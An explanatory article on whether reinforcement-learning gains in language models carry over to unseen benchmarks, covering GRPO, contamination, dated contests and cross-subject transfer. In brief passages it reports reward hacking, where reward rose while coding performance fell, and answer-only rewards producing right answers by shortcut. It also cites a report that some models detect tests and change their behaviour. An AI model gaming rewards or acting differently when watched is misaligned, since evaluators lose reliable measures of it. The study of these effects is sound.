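# Do reinforcement-learning gains in language models carry over to unseen benchmarks, and how much is benchmark contamination?

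## What does it mean for a tuned model to generalise to an unseen benchmark?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then tune it in further rounds. One of those rounds is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem several times, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Models tuned this way often do much better on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an agreed way of marking. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that a model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during such training.

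A higher score on a competition mathematics benchmark doesn't show how far the gain generalises. The model may have become better at reasoning in general or only at competition mathematics, or it may have seen the questions before, and the results table would look the same in all three cases.

Research teams use these tables to decide which training recipe to keep, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a suite of benchmarks built for choosing between recipes during development. Companies consult scores before they buy. Laboratories and governments use tests to judge whether a model could help someone break into a computer network, where a mistake in either direction is serious. Leaked questions can make a model look more dangerous than it is, and a developer who retests only mathematics after a gain there would miss any improvement that carried over to hacking. AAP's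 *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an international expert report, states that some models can now tell a test from ordinary use and change their behaviour accordingly.

### From raw text to reinforcement learning

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the data, training the model to predict the next token of text. Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI whose makers published all of its training data, was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens at this stage. It was then trained on another 100 billion in "midtraining", a stage weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and worked reasoning in that mix to prepare the model for later tuning, so even an untuned model may have been trained on a good deal of exam-style material.

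A pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches it to answer them by training it to imitate example responses. Like pretraining, SFT raises the probability of the text in the training set.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores for its own responses instead of on examples to imitate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which one they would prefer. The reward model then scores each of the language model's responses as a whole. This needs no reference answer, so it works for a poem or a piece of advice. Its weakness is that the reward model only approximates people's preferences. *DeepSeek-R1* documents a run in which the reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, got worse.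 DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), named in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), replaces the reward model with a checker. In mathematics, the checker compares the final answer with a reference and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In programming, it runs the code against test cases. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares the RLHF and RLVR objectives, which really differ only in the reward term. RLVR uses a yes-or-no check of the final answer where RLHF uses a learned score of the whole response. A checker is harder to exploit than a reward model, but it works only for tasks that have an answer to check.

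Developers combine the stages in different orders. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 went through SFT, then a method that learns directly from preference pairs, and finally RLVR. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, whose score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, without SFT. "Base model" here therefore means the model before the reinforcement learning under study, regardless of any earlier training.

### One step of GRPO

Much of this research uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a lighter variant of an older method, PPO. PPO trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, whereas GRPO samples several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the estimate.

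Suppose the training question asks how many divisors 360 has. The answer is 24. The model writes eight solutions, with some randomness in each, and three of them end in 24. The rewards are three 1s and five 0s, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.484. Each solution then gets an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

This comes to +1.29 for each of the three correct solutions and −0.77 for each of the five wrong ones. The update adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens of the correct solutions more probable in their context and those of the wrong solutions less probable. To limit the change, a clip removes the incentive to push a token's probability beyond a set ratio to its old value, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. The process then repeats with the next questions. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400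 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question.

If only one of the eight solutions had been right, its advantage would have been +2.65, so GRPO reinforces rare successes most strongly. If all eight had been right, or all eight wrong, every advantage would have been zero and, as *RePO* (2025) points out, the question would have supplied no reward signal. GRPO thus learns from questions that the model answers correctly some of the time.

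The checker also evaluates only the final answer. A solution that reaches 24 through faulty reasoning receives the same +1.29 as a sound one. A solution that reaches 24 but writes it where the answer extractor cannot find it receives 0, so the model learns layout as well as mathematics, and part of a later score rise can be this "format gain". *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that even rewards assigned by coin flip, regardless of correctness, raised one model's score on a standard mathematics test.

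The update can affect more than the model's answers about the divisors of 360, because the same weights also produce its programs, legal summaries and letters. Only testing can show whether and how those have changed.

### The benchmarks and how to read a score

Eight benchmarks recur in this literature.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | What decides the score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Solve 500 competition problems taken from a larger collection, MATH | Final answer |
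| AIME | Solve the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for high-school students with 30 problems a year | Final number |
| GSM8K | Solve grade-school word problems | Final number |
| LiveCodeBench | Write programs for recent contest problems, with new ones added over time | Test cases |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions across general and academic knowledge | Chosen option |
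| IFEval | Follow instructions about the form of a response, such as its length | A program that checks the form |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Respond to open-ended requests | How often a judge model prefers the response to a reference model's, adjusted for length |
| Arena-Hard | Respond to difficult open-ended requests | How often a judge model prefers the response to that of an older GPT-4 |

The usual measure for problems with a checkable answer is pass@1, the share solved in one attempt. Because a model's output varies between attempts, careful evaluators run each problem many times and average the results. DeepSeek ran each AIME problem 64 times on its models.

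Pass@k is the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The earlier divisor question, with three correct solutions in eight, has a pass@1 of 37.5%. There are 70 ways to pick four of the eight solutions, and only five of them contain no correct one, so its pass@4 is 65/70, or 93%. The two measures can differ widely. A model that gets a problem right once in a hundred tries has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of about 92%.

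Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used large values of k to test whether RLVR gives a model new abilities. Tuned models beat their base models at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR had made the models quicker to find solutions that the base model could already find. Yin and colleagues did not see base models overtake tuned ones on 90 AIME problems, but they stopped at k = 32, which may be too early for this to happen.

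A gain in pass@1 can still be useful even if Yue and colleagues are right, since most users ask only once. But comparing the tuned model with the base model is fair only at equal k. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, complain that reports often allow the tuned model more attempts.

### A ladder of tests

"The model generalises" is an unfinished sentence until someone says to what. The possible tests form a rough ladder.

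Tests of generalisation can be ranked by how far they are from the training data. The closest test reuses the training questions themselves. A high score there shows that the training worked as an optimisation, but memory could account for all of it. The next is a held-out split, which contains questions from the same source that were set aside before training began. Success there rules out pure recall of individual training questions, though the model may still have learned patterns specific to the source, such as its common topics and the usual shape of its answers. The model can't rely on those patterns when it is tested on new problems of the same kind from a different source, such as this year's AIME for a model trained on older contest problems. A more distant test uses another subject, such as code or law for a model trained on mathematics. The most distant test uses open-ended requests,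 which have no reference answer, and a judge weighs qualities such as tone and completeness that no checker ever rewarded.

The ladder is a simplification. Problems can be harder than the training problems but of the same kind, and a model may do better on a new subject than on harder problems in the old one. A test's rung also depends as much on the model as on the test itself. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, treated AIME 2024 as possibly familiar to their models from pretraining and AIME 2025 as probably new to them, based only on the dates.

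Studies of AI agents, which act in an environment over many steps, make a similar distinction. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) treats unseen tasks in the training environment as in-domain validation and uses the term "cross-domain generalization" only for unseen environments.

An experiment by Yin and colleagues shows how much one model's apparent generalisation can vary between rungs. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, with RLVR on 5,000 problems from the MATH training set.

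| Rung | Test | Base model (%) | After RLVR on mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out split | MATH-500 | 71.6 | 79.8 |
| New problems of the same kind | AIME 2024–2026 | 7.7 | 14.3 |
| Another subject | HumanEval (programming) | 58.5 | 82.9 |
| Another subject | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 43.4 | 43.4 |
| Open-ended requests | AlpacaEval 2 | 4.3 | 29.9 |
| Open-ended requests | Arena-Hard | 26.5 | 64.2 |

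Training on mathematics apparently generalised to programming, where the model's score rose by 24 points, more than it rose in mathematics itself. However, the same base model gained almost exactly as much in programming when Yin and colleagues trained it on chat requests with a reward model, so much of that gain evidently does not depend on practising mathematics. The mathematics training did not generalise to science at all. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, it raised the score from 4.3 to 29.9, while the chat-trained version reached 61.2.

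R1-Zero shows the same unevenness on a much larger scale. DeepSeek also tuned the same pretrained model more conventionally to produce DeepSeek-V3. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME 2024 against DeepSeek-V3's 39.2%, but 46.6% against 86.1% on IFEval and 24.7% against 70.0% on AlpacaEval 2. DeepSeek attributed the weaker results to training that focused narrowly on reasoning tasks, and added further stages to improve them.

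Papers often claim broader generalisation than they test. A typical paper trains a model on contest problems, tests it on MATH-500 and reports better "reasoning", which most readers will take to include other subjects. The result may not even show generalisation to unseen maths questions, because the base model may have seen some of the MATH-500 questions during pretraining. Wu and colleagues argue that this happened with the Qwen2.5 models, on which much of this research relies.

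### Where contamination comes from

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in the data used at any stage of a model's training. Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, note that the field has no agreed definition, but they usefully sort cases by when in the model's life cycle the leak happens and by how closely the leaked text resembles the test.

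Contamination can enter most easily during pretraining, because benchmark questions and their solutions are on public web pages. DeepSeek removed about six million texts from the mathematical part of its pretraining data alone because they shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question or solution. Most developers do not publish their pretraining data, so outsiders cannot check it, and Ettinger and colleagues give that as a reason for releasing theirs. A leak in pretraining can distort a comparison of the same model before and after reinforcement learning, even though both versions saw the questions. If the base model has partly memorised an answer and produces it one time in five, reinforcement learning can make it produce that answer every time, and the difference will look like learning.

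SFT data can leak a question together with a full worked solution, which training then teaches the model to reproduce. Reinforcement-learning prompts can leak the question without a solution, and the reward then steers the model towards the right answer. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, copied word for word in the reinforcement-learning data of Olmo 3's Instruct version. Olmo's developers had reported scores on that benchmark and have since corrected the error. Spiesberger and colleagues could find the copies only because the data are public. Tao and colleagues argue that leaks at this stage are hard to detect from the model's behaviour, because most detectors look for text to which the model gives an unusually high probability,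 and reinforcement learning does not train on the probability of a given text.

Test information can also leak through developers' choices. Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and choose one to report. If they choose by test score, they select for luck as well as quality, even though no test question enters the training data. This is closely related to contamination, though strictly a separate problem. On a 30-problem AIME, each problem is worth 3.3 points, so a few lucky answers can raise the score considerably.

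*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) reports that using each benchmark's own best checkpoint, instead of the checkpoint at a fixed point in training, raised scores by an average of 1.98 points for the baseline methods and 1.71 for the paper's own. These increases are larger than the one-point margins that often separate rival algorithms, though small compared with a 20-point gain. The paper also notes that most RLVR papers do not specify how they chose their checkpoints.

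Papers differ in how strictly they separate model development from testing. *INFUSER* (2026) selects checkpoints with 2,000 questions drawn from the same sources as its benchmarks, and acknowledges that some may overlap with the test questions. *AIPO* (2026) selects them with a set-aside part of the training data and never consults the test sets. Lambert and colleagues went further with Tülu 3, keeping a second suite of benchmarks whose scores they did not look at while developing the model.

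Training data can overlap with a benchmark question in several forms. For example, a MATH-500 question that Wu and colleagues reproduce asks how many whole numbers n above 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. The answer is 7, because 24 has eight divisors and n = 1 does not count. An exact copy in the training data repeats the wording. A paraphrase might ask how many exponents above 1 turn some whole number into 16,777,216. A translation might put the question into Chinese, and a same-template question might ask about 3³⁶, where the answer is 8.

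Filters that look for shared runs of words catch exact copies but can easily miss paraphrases and translations. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that its filter cannot exclude paraphrases and that benchmarks released before 2024 may therefore be contaminated.

Researchers disagree about the same-template question, which gives away the method (count the divisors, subtract one) but not the answer. A pupil who practises on last year's exam paper has not cheated, and some researchers whom Cheng and colleagues survey would likewise call this kind of familiarity with a task legitimate. Spiesberger and colleagues apply a stricter standard, under which a training item duplicates a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second, even when the first poses a more general problem.

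Spiesberger and colleagues also measured the effect of such practice. They used SFT to train Olmo 3 on reworked versions of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories, and then tested it on both halves. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on each, including the half it had not trained on. Accuracy did not change on a related benchmark of detective puzzles, but that test is weak because Olmo 3 scored close to chance there to begin with. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalization" for this pattern, in which a model improves on unseen questions from the same benchmark but not on a related benchmark.

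## Do gains carry over to new competition mathematics problems?

A dated test scores a model on a contest held after its developers fixed the training data, then compares that score with the model's scores on earlier contests of the same kind. The new questions did not exist when the developers collected the data, so they cannot have leaked word for word, and remembering old questions is no help in answering them.

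Exam dates need to be checked against each model's release date. *Seirênes* (2026), which describes training models on problems with added distractions, lists release dates for its three base models. One came out in September 2024, so AIME 2025 was new to it. The other two came out in August 2025, six months after that exam, and could have been trained on it. AIME 2026 is new to all three, as is the February 2026 edition of HMMT, the Harvard-MIT tournament for high-school students.

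The date of the reinforcement-learning data also matters. Many studies train on DAPO, a public collection of contest problems with checkable answers. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) reports that 53 of 135 AIME questions from 2022 to 2026 overlap with it. Removing those 53, and two more that overlap with the paper's validation data, leaves only 2 of the 30 questions from 2022 and 4 of the 30 from 2023, but all 60 from 2024 and 2025. A gain on AIME 2022 after training on DAPO is therefore measured almost entirely on training questions.

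*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) is an ongoing service that tests leading models on each new contest within hours or days of its end. It takes four answers to each question and averages the marks. The paper covers more than 50 models and 162 problems from seven competitions.

Two DeepSeek models in that collection come close to a before-and-after comparison. DeepSeek-V3 scored 25.0% on AIME 2025, and DeepSeek-R1, the company's reasoning model, scored 70.0%. On HMMT 2025, which is harder, they scored 13.3% and 41.7%. DeepSeek built both models from the same pretrained model and released them before either contest took place, so R1's gains carried over to problems that were not yet public. R1 also went through SFT on worked reasoning, so we can't attribute all 45 points of the AIME gain to reinforcement learning. But R1-Zero, which skipped SFT, made a gain of similar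 size on AIME 2024.

### When a score drops from one year to the next

Models often do worse on a new AIME than on old ones. Leakage would produce that pattern, but so would a harder exam.

*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) tries to measure how much of one model's lower score on new problems is due to its memory of old ones. The model, whose training data ended in July 2024, scored 58.5% on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and 36.7% (11 out of 30) on AIME 2025. It finished its reasoning on 62.0% of the old problems but only 36.7% of the new ones. When it finished, it was right 90.3% of the time on the old problems and every time on the new ones. When it didn't finish, it still gave the right answer on 6.6% of the old problems but none of the new ones. The paper attributes these answers to partial memory. They account for about 2.5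 of the 22 points lost, and the paper attributes the rest to the new problems being harder or less familiar. That may be right, but a model that partly remembers a problem could also finish its reasoning sooner, so memory may also have raised the 62.0% figure.

Human results offer a better control, because contestants see each year's questions for the first time. Suppose the 90th-percentile score among contestants is 60% one year and 50% the next. If a model's score also falls from 60% to 50%, it has dropped as far as the human score, so the drop is no evidence of a leak. A fall from 80% to 50% is much larger than the change in difficulty would suggest.

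Balunovic and colleagues made this comparison for 2024 and 2025. Many models scored higher on AIME 2024 than expected from their 2025 scores and the human results, often by 10 to 20 points. For QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, the gap was about 40 points. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, which is less well known and so less likely to be in training data. Leakage explains that difference well. It also fits evidence from Wu and colleagues and from Tu and colleagues that Qwen models can recall some AIME 2024 questions from a fragment but almost none from AIME 2025.

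The method assumes that each year's contestants are about equally strong, and that questions that are hard for people are also hard for models. If the 2024 exam suited language models, it would have raised many models' scores at once, even without a leak. Sampling error on a 30-question exam also makes the excess for any single model less certain.

New contests can also include problems that resemble older ones. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web for the 2025 questions and found that 8 of the 30 AIME problems and one HMMT problem were already online in a similar form. Most of these were among the easier problems, and the researchers judged that the overall results were unaffected.

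So an AIME 2024 score from this period probably overstates the model's ability, in many cases by 10 points or more. R1's lead over V3 on AIME 2025 remains, because it does not depend on AIME 2024 scores.

Academic experiments are far smaller than DeepSeek's, and so are their gains. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ordinary RLVR on 3,000 problems from the MATH training set. Its score rose from 71.0% to 76.2% on MATH-500 and from 46.2% to 52.8% on the 2023 AMC, the qualifying round for the AIME. It rose only from 9.8% to 11.6% on AIME 2024 and from 89.1% to 89.4% on GSM8K. All four tests are older than the model, so it could have seen them in training. Yin and colleagues did include newer exams when they tested a similarly trained model, whose AIME average nearly doubled.

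Lee and colleagues also tried a different reward. They cut the model's reasoning short, gave the fragment to a second model and added a reward if that model could finish the problem correctly. Accuracy reached 14.8% on AIME 2024 and 92.0% on GSM8K, with the same base model and the same problems. How far a gain carries over evidently depends on what is rewarded as well as on the questions.

### Training on something other than contests

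A model trained on contest problems may have learned the habits of the people who write them. One way to avoid this is to train the model on something else and then test it on contest problems.

Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on artificial puzzles about strings of digits. Each puzzle gives the code of a function and an output, and the model has to find inputs that produce that output. For example, a function that sorts digits turns both 3142 and 2413 into 1234. They trained one version of the model only on functions like this, where several inputs give the same output, and required it to find two such inputs. For a second version, half the training used functions where each output has exactly one input.

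Both versions learned the basic task about equally well, with the first reaching roughly 90%. The first version usually worked backwards through the function on familiar puzzles, but on most of the harder sets it did so less than half the time and otherwise tried digits blindly. Its accuracy fell to 6% when Pang and Wang used functions that change the length of the string. The second version kept working backwards much more often and did far better on those puzzles.

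They then gave both versions ordinary mathematics tests, with no further training.

| Test | Before training (%) | Two-answer puzzles only (%) | Both kinds of puzzle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 76.0 | 77.2 | 75.8 |
| Minerva-Math | 36.0 | 34.9 | 37.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 37.6 | 38.1 | 39.9 |
| AMC 2023 | 47.5 | 55.0 | 62.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
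| Average | 35.1 | 35.9 | 39.8 |

Pang and Wang read problems on which the two versions disagreed. The version with mixed training more often followed the structure of a problem, for example by keeping track of a full set of divisors. The other version was more reliable at long mechanical work such as polynomial division. Pang and Wang conclude that different puzzles transferred different skills, but they do not propose the puzzles as a way to improve at mathematics.

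The caution is justified. Most of the mixed version's 4.7-point average gain comes from nine more correct answers on the three short exams, six of them on the AMC. On the three larger tests, the changes range from −0.2 to +2.3 points. AIME 2025 is the only test in the table newer than the base model, and the three scores there, one, zero and three questions out of 30, are only weak evidence of transfer to new contest problems.

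The evidence is firmer for a different kind of training, though on easier mathematics. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, taught Qwen3-4B to disprove false theorems. They made each false theorem by removing one condition from a true undergraduate theorem. For example, every continuous function on a closed interval is bounded, but without "continuous" the claim is false, and an unbounded function on the interval disproves it. A short program checks whether the model's counterexample meets the remaining conditions and violates the conclusion.

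Zouak and colleagues used SFT on worked counterexamples, then reinforcement learning with the checker as the reward. They repeated the process four times from different random starting points. On GSM8K, the share of correct answers was 0.83 before training, 0.82 after SFT and 0.88 after reinforcement learning. The training included no word problems, no GSM8K examples and nothing that taught GSM8K's answer format, so something learned during reinforcement learning carried over. SFT also did some harm. On a separate set of true theorems, presented in the training format, the share the model recognised as true fell from 0.27 to zero after SFT, and reinforcement learning with a simple reward for success raised it to 0.66.

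The other scores are harder to interpret. The MATH-500 score rose from 0.13 to 0.55 after SFT and 0.65 after reinforcement learning, but Zouak and colleagues say the base model scored so low largely because it did not put its answers where the extractor looked. On AIME 2024, the only contest paper they used, the score rose from zero to 0.07 after SFT and 0.08 after reinforcement learning. Even the GSM8K gain may come partly from tidier output. On the theorem test, the base model ran out of space mid-reasoning on 62% of the questions. If that sometimes happened on GSM8K too, the model could have raised its score by learning to finish its answers, without reasoning any better.

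### Right answers by shortcut

Most contest benchmarks score only the final answer, so a model's results can improve without its solutions getting better. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) built two puzzles in which they could check the solution as well as the answer.

In the first, the model is given a list of numbers and must find the longest rising sequence, skipping numbers where necessary. For 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, the solution is 335, 452, 606 and the answer is its length, 3. Alam and Rastogi trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by rewarding only the answer, then tested it on lists of different lengths from those in training. They drew 256 responses to each question and took the most common one. The trained model's answers were right 58% of the time, more often than the base model's, but its sequences were right only about 8% of the time. It stopped writing out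 its reasoning after a few training updates.

The trained model seems to have learned to estimate the sequence's length from surface features of the list. Alam and Rastogi found that features such as the list's length and how often its numbers rise explained 74% of the variation in the trained model's answers and none in the base model's. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the correct answers also depend on those features, so the answers of a model that properly solved every puzzle would be predictable too. The wrong sequences are better evidence, although the model could have found the length properly and still written the wrong sequence, since the reward gave it no reason to write the sequence correctly.

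In the second puzzle, the model had to fit as many activities as possible into a timetable without overlaps. It was again rewarded only for the final number, but this time its timetables improved along with its answers. The most common timetable was exactly right in 34% of cases, up from 0.4%.

This result also bears on Yue and colleagues' argument that base models overtake tuned ones when both get many attempts. With 256 attempts, the base model found the right number of activities almost every time, slightly more often than the tuned model. But the number is small enough that 256 guesses will usually include it, so the base model's lead was mostly luck, at least on this kind of puzzle. When Alam and Rastogi required the exact timetable, the tuned model solved 64% of the puzzles within 256 attempts and the base model solved 14%.

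There is still reason to doubt that the tuned model's written working led to its answers. The standard method begins by sorting the activities by finishing time, and the models often began with what looked like a sorted list. In their best version, the list was in the right order only about 2% of the time, so it is very unlikely to have guided the timetable that followed. Alam and Rastogi describe the gains on the timetable puzzle as real and those on the number puzzle as superficial. Rewarding the whole solution instead of the answer helped with both puzzles, and raised the share of correct sequences in the number puzzle from about 8% to 42%.

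A dated AIME would not reveal a shortcut of this kind, because it is also graded only on the final number. Proofs are harder to fake. Balunovic and colleagues had human graders mark six models on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants must prove their answers. GPT-5, which had scored 95.0% on AIME 2025, scored 38%, even though it could choose its best proof from 32 attempts. Olympiad problems are also much harder than AIME problems, so shortcuts do not account for the whole gap.

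### The frontier in 2026

That gap has since closed. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on AIME 2026 and on HMMT February 2026, and 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, another proof contest. The best model available before the 2025 olympiad scored just under 5% on that year's problems. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, after all three contests, so its release date does not rule out training on the problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February, a month before the 2026 olympiad, and scored 74.4% on it. The open model DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale, run in a program that made it check and revise its proofs, scored 86% on the 2025 Putnam, a contest for American undergraduates. The official graders marked its work, and the score would have placed it among the top three human entrants.

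Contests no longer separate the best models, and MathArena has retired its contest benchmarks. Each month its team now takes questions from newly published research papers for a benchmark called ArXivMath. The models can run calculations but cannot access the internet. Since August 2026 the team has favoured papers that settle an open question, and 25 of August's 57 questions came from such papers.

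| Model | August (%) | September (%) | October (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.5 | 91.5 | 90.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.0 | 82.1 | 79.8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | 64.9 | 64.2 | 45.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 (open) | 43.9 | 45.3 | 38.3 |

GPT-6.1 Sol correctly answered at least 92% of August's 25 questions from papers that settled open problems, even if all its misses that month were among them. Dekoninck and colleagues find that a model's scores on editions from before and after its release are almost always very consistent, as expected if leaks had little effect. No human contestants take these tests, so a month's difficulty can be judged only from other models' scores. Kimi's score fell 18 points in October, much more than any other model's, and the reason isn't clear from the scores alone.

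A model can still get a final answer right by guessing. A companion benchmark requires models to write proofs that a computer can check line by line. Claude Opus 5.5 leads that benchmark with 47.2%, ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol with 35.8%.

Other results support the same conclusion. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard, mostly private problems that mathematicians wrote for the benchmark. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version of FrontierMath's hardest tier, where the best score in July 2025 was about 5%. The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about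 how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

A model that solves a previously unsolved problem can't have recalled the proof, because no solution had been published. It may well have combined techniques it had read about, as mathematicians do. Recall is therefore not the whole explanation for what these systems can do. The companies have not disclosed how they trained them, so outsiders cannot measure how much reinforcement learning contributed by comparing the same model before and after it, as they roughly can with DeepSeek-V3 and R1.

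## Do gains carry over to other subjects, such as code, law and medicine?

Reinforcement learning on mathematics often also improves a model's programming ability. In law, medicine and other subjects that depend on knowledge, the measured gains are smaller, and some models get worse.

Three studies disagree less than their main findings suggest, because they started from different kinds of model and marked the answers in different ways. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that gains from mathematics training carried over to most other tasks. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that gains mostly stayed within the subject of the training. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained two models on the same mathematics problems and found that, on many other tests, one improved while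 the other got worse.

### One model trained only on mathematics

Huan and colleagues started from Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters, and about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy with GRPO, rewarding only correct final answers. For comparison, they used SFT to train a second copy to imitate a larger Qwen model's long solutions to the same problems, keeping only solutions that ended in the right answer. A third copy imitated shorter solutions that the larger model had written without its "thinking" mode.

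| Test | Before (%) | After SFT on long solutions (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HEAD-QA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (conversation about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
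| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) improved the model's contest mathematics by about the same amount. Reinforcement learning also raised its programming score by 11 points and left its instruction-following almost unchanged, while SFT lowered its programming score by 8 points and its score on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, by 27.

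SFT did this damage by teaching the model to reason at length about everything. One example is a request to repeat the prompt word for word and then write a resignation email. The model trained by reinforcement learning did both. The SFT model produced more than 3,000 tokens of repetitive reasoning about the instructions and never wrote the email.

Reinforcement learning changes the model less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does, partly because it trains the model on its own attempts, which it was already fairly likely to write, while SFT trains it to imitate text from another source, however unlikely. Huan and colleagues measured how far each method moved the model's next-token probabilities. On IFEval requests, the divergence from the original model was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after SFT on the shorter solutions. They used a learning rate 50 times higher for SFT,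 so larger steps may account for part of the difference.

Cheng and colleagues cite two papers that support the contrast. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on arithmetic and navigation tasks, and found that the models trained by reinforcement learning coped better when the rules or the look of the images changed. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) identified training on the model's own text as a major reason why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting.

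The SFT losses probably overstate how much ability the model lost. HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. The SFT copy's score of 2.3% suggests that it rarely gave an answer the extractor could parse. The original model also scored below chance, at 35.7%.

Huan and colleagues also scored 15 other models, all but one of them released by other teams. The average score on the last four tests in the table fell for all nine SFT models and rose for five of the six trained by reinforcement learning. But all six had started as raw pretrained models, whereas seven of the nine SFT models had started from versions already tuned to follow instructions, whose scores had further to fall. The one reinforcement-learning model that did not gain on average, DAPO-Qwen-32B, made by far the largest AIME gain of the six, from 10.7% to 57.0%. Its IFEval score fell from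 83.8% to 59.8%, so reinforcement learning can evidently cause forgetting too.

### How an index can mislead

Huan and colleagues sum up these results in a Transferability Index. For each test, they compute a relative gain:

relative gain = (score after − score before) ÷ score before

They average the relative gains within a group of tests and compare the result with the average for mathematics:

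index = 100 × average relative gain in the group ÷ average relative gain in mathematics

A positive index means the model also improved outside mathematics. For the copy trained by reinforcement learning, the relative gains in mathematics are 3.28 on AIME 2024, 3.09 on AIME 2025 (from 9.3% to 38.0%), 0.45 on MATH-500 and 0.21 on OlympiadBench (from 27.9% to 33.8%). They average 1.76. In the group that Huan and colleagues call "non-reasoning", the relative gains are 1.82 on CoQA, 0.14 on HaluEval, 0.09 on MC-TACO and 0.01 on IFEval, an average of 0.52. The index is therefore about 29.

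CoQA accounts for 88% of that group's total. Its score rose by 18 points from a base of only 10, which the formula counts as a 182% rise. Without CoQA, the index would be below 5. ACPBench likewise accounts for 87% of the total in the "other reasoning" group. For that group, Huan and colleagues report an average score of 60.0% after reinforcement learning and an index of 79.6, but the four scores average 51.0% and give an index of about 84.

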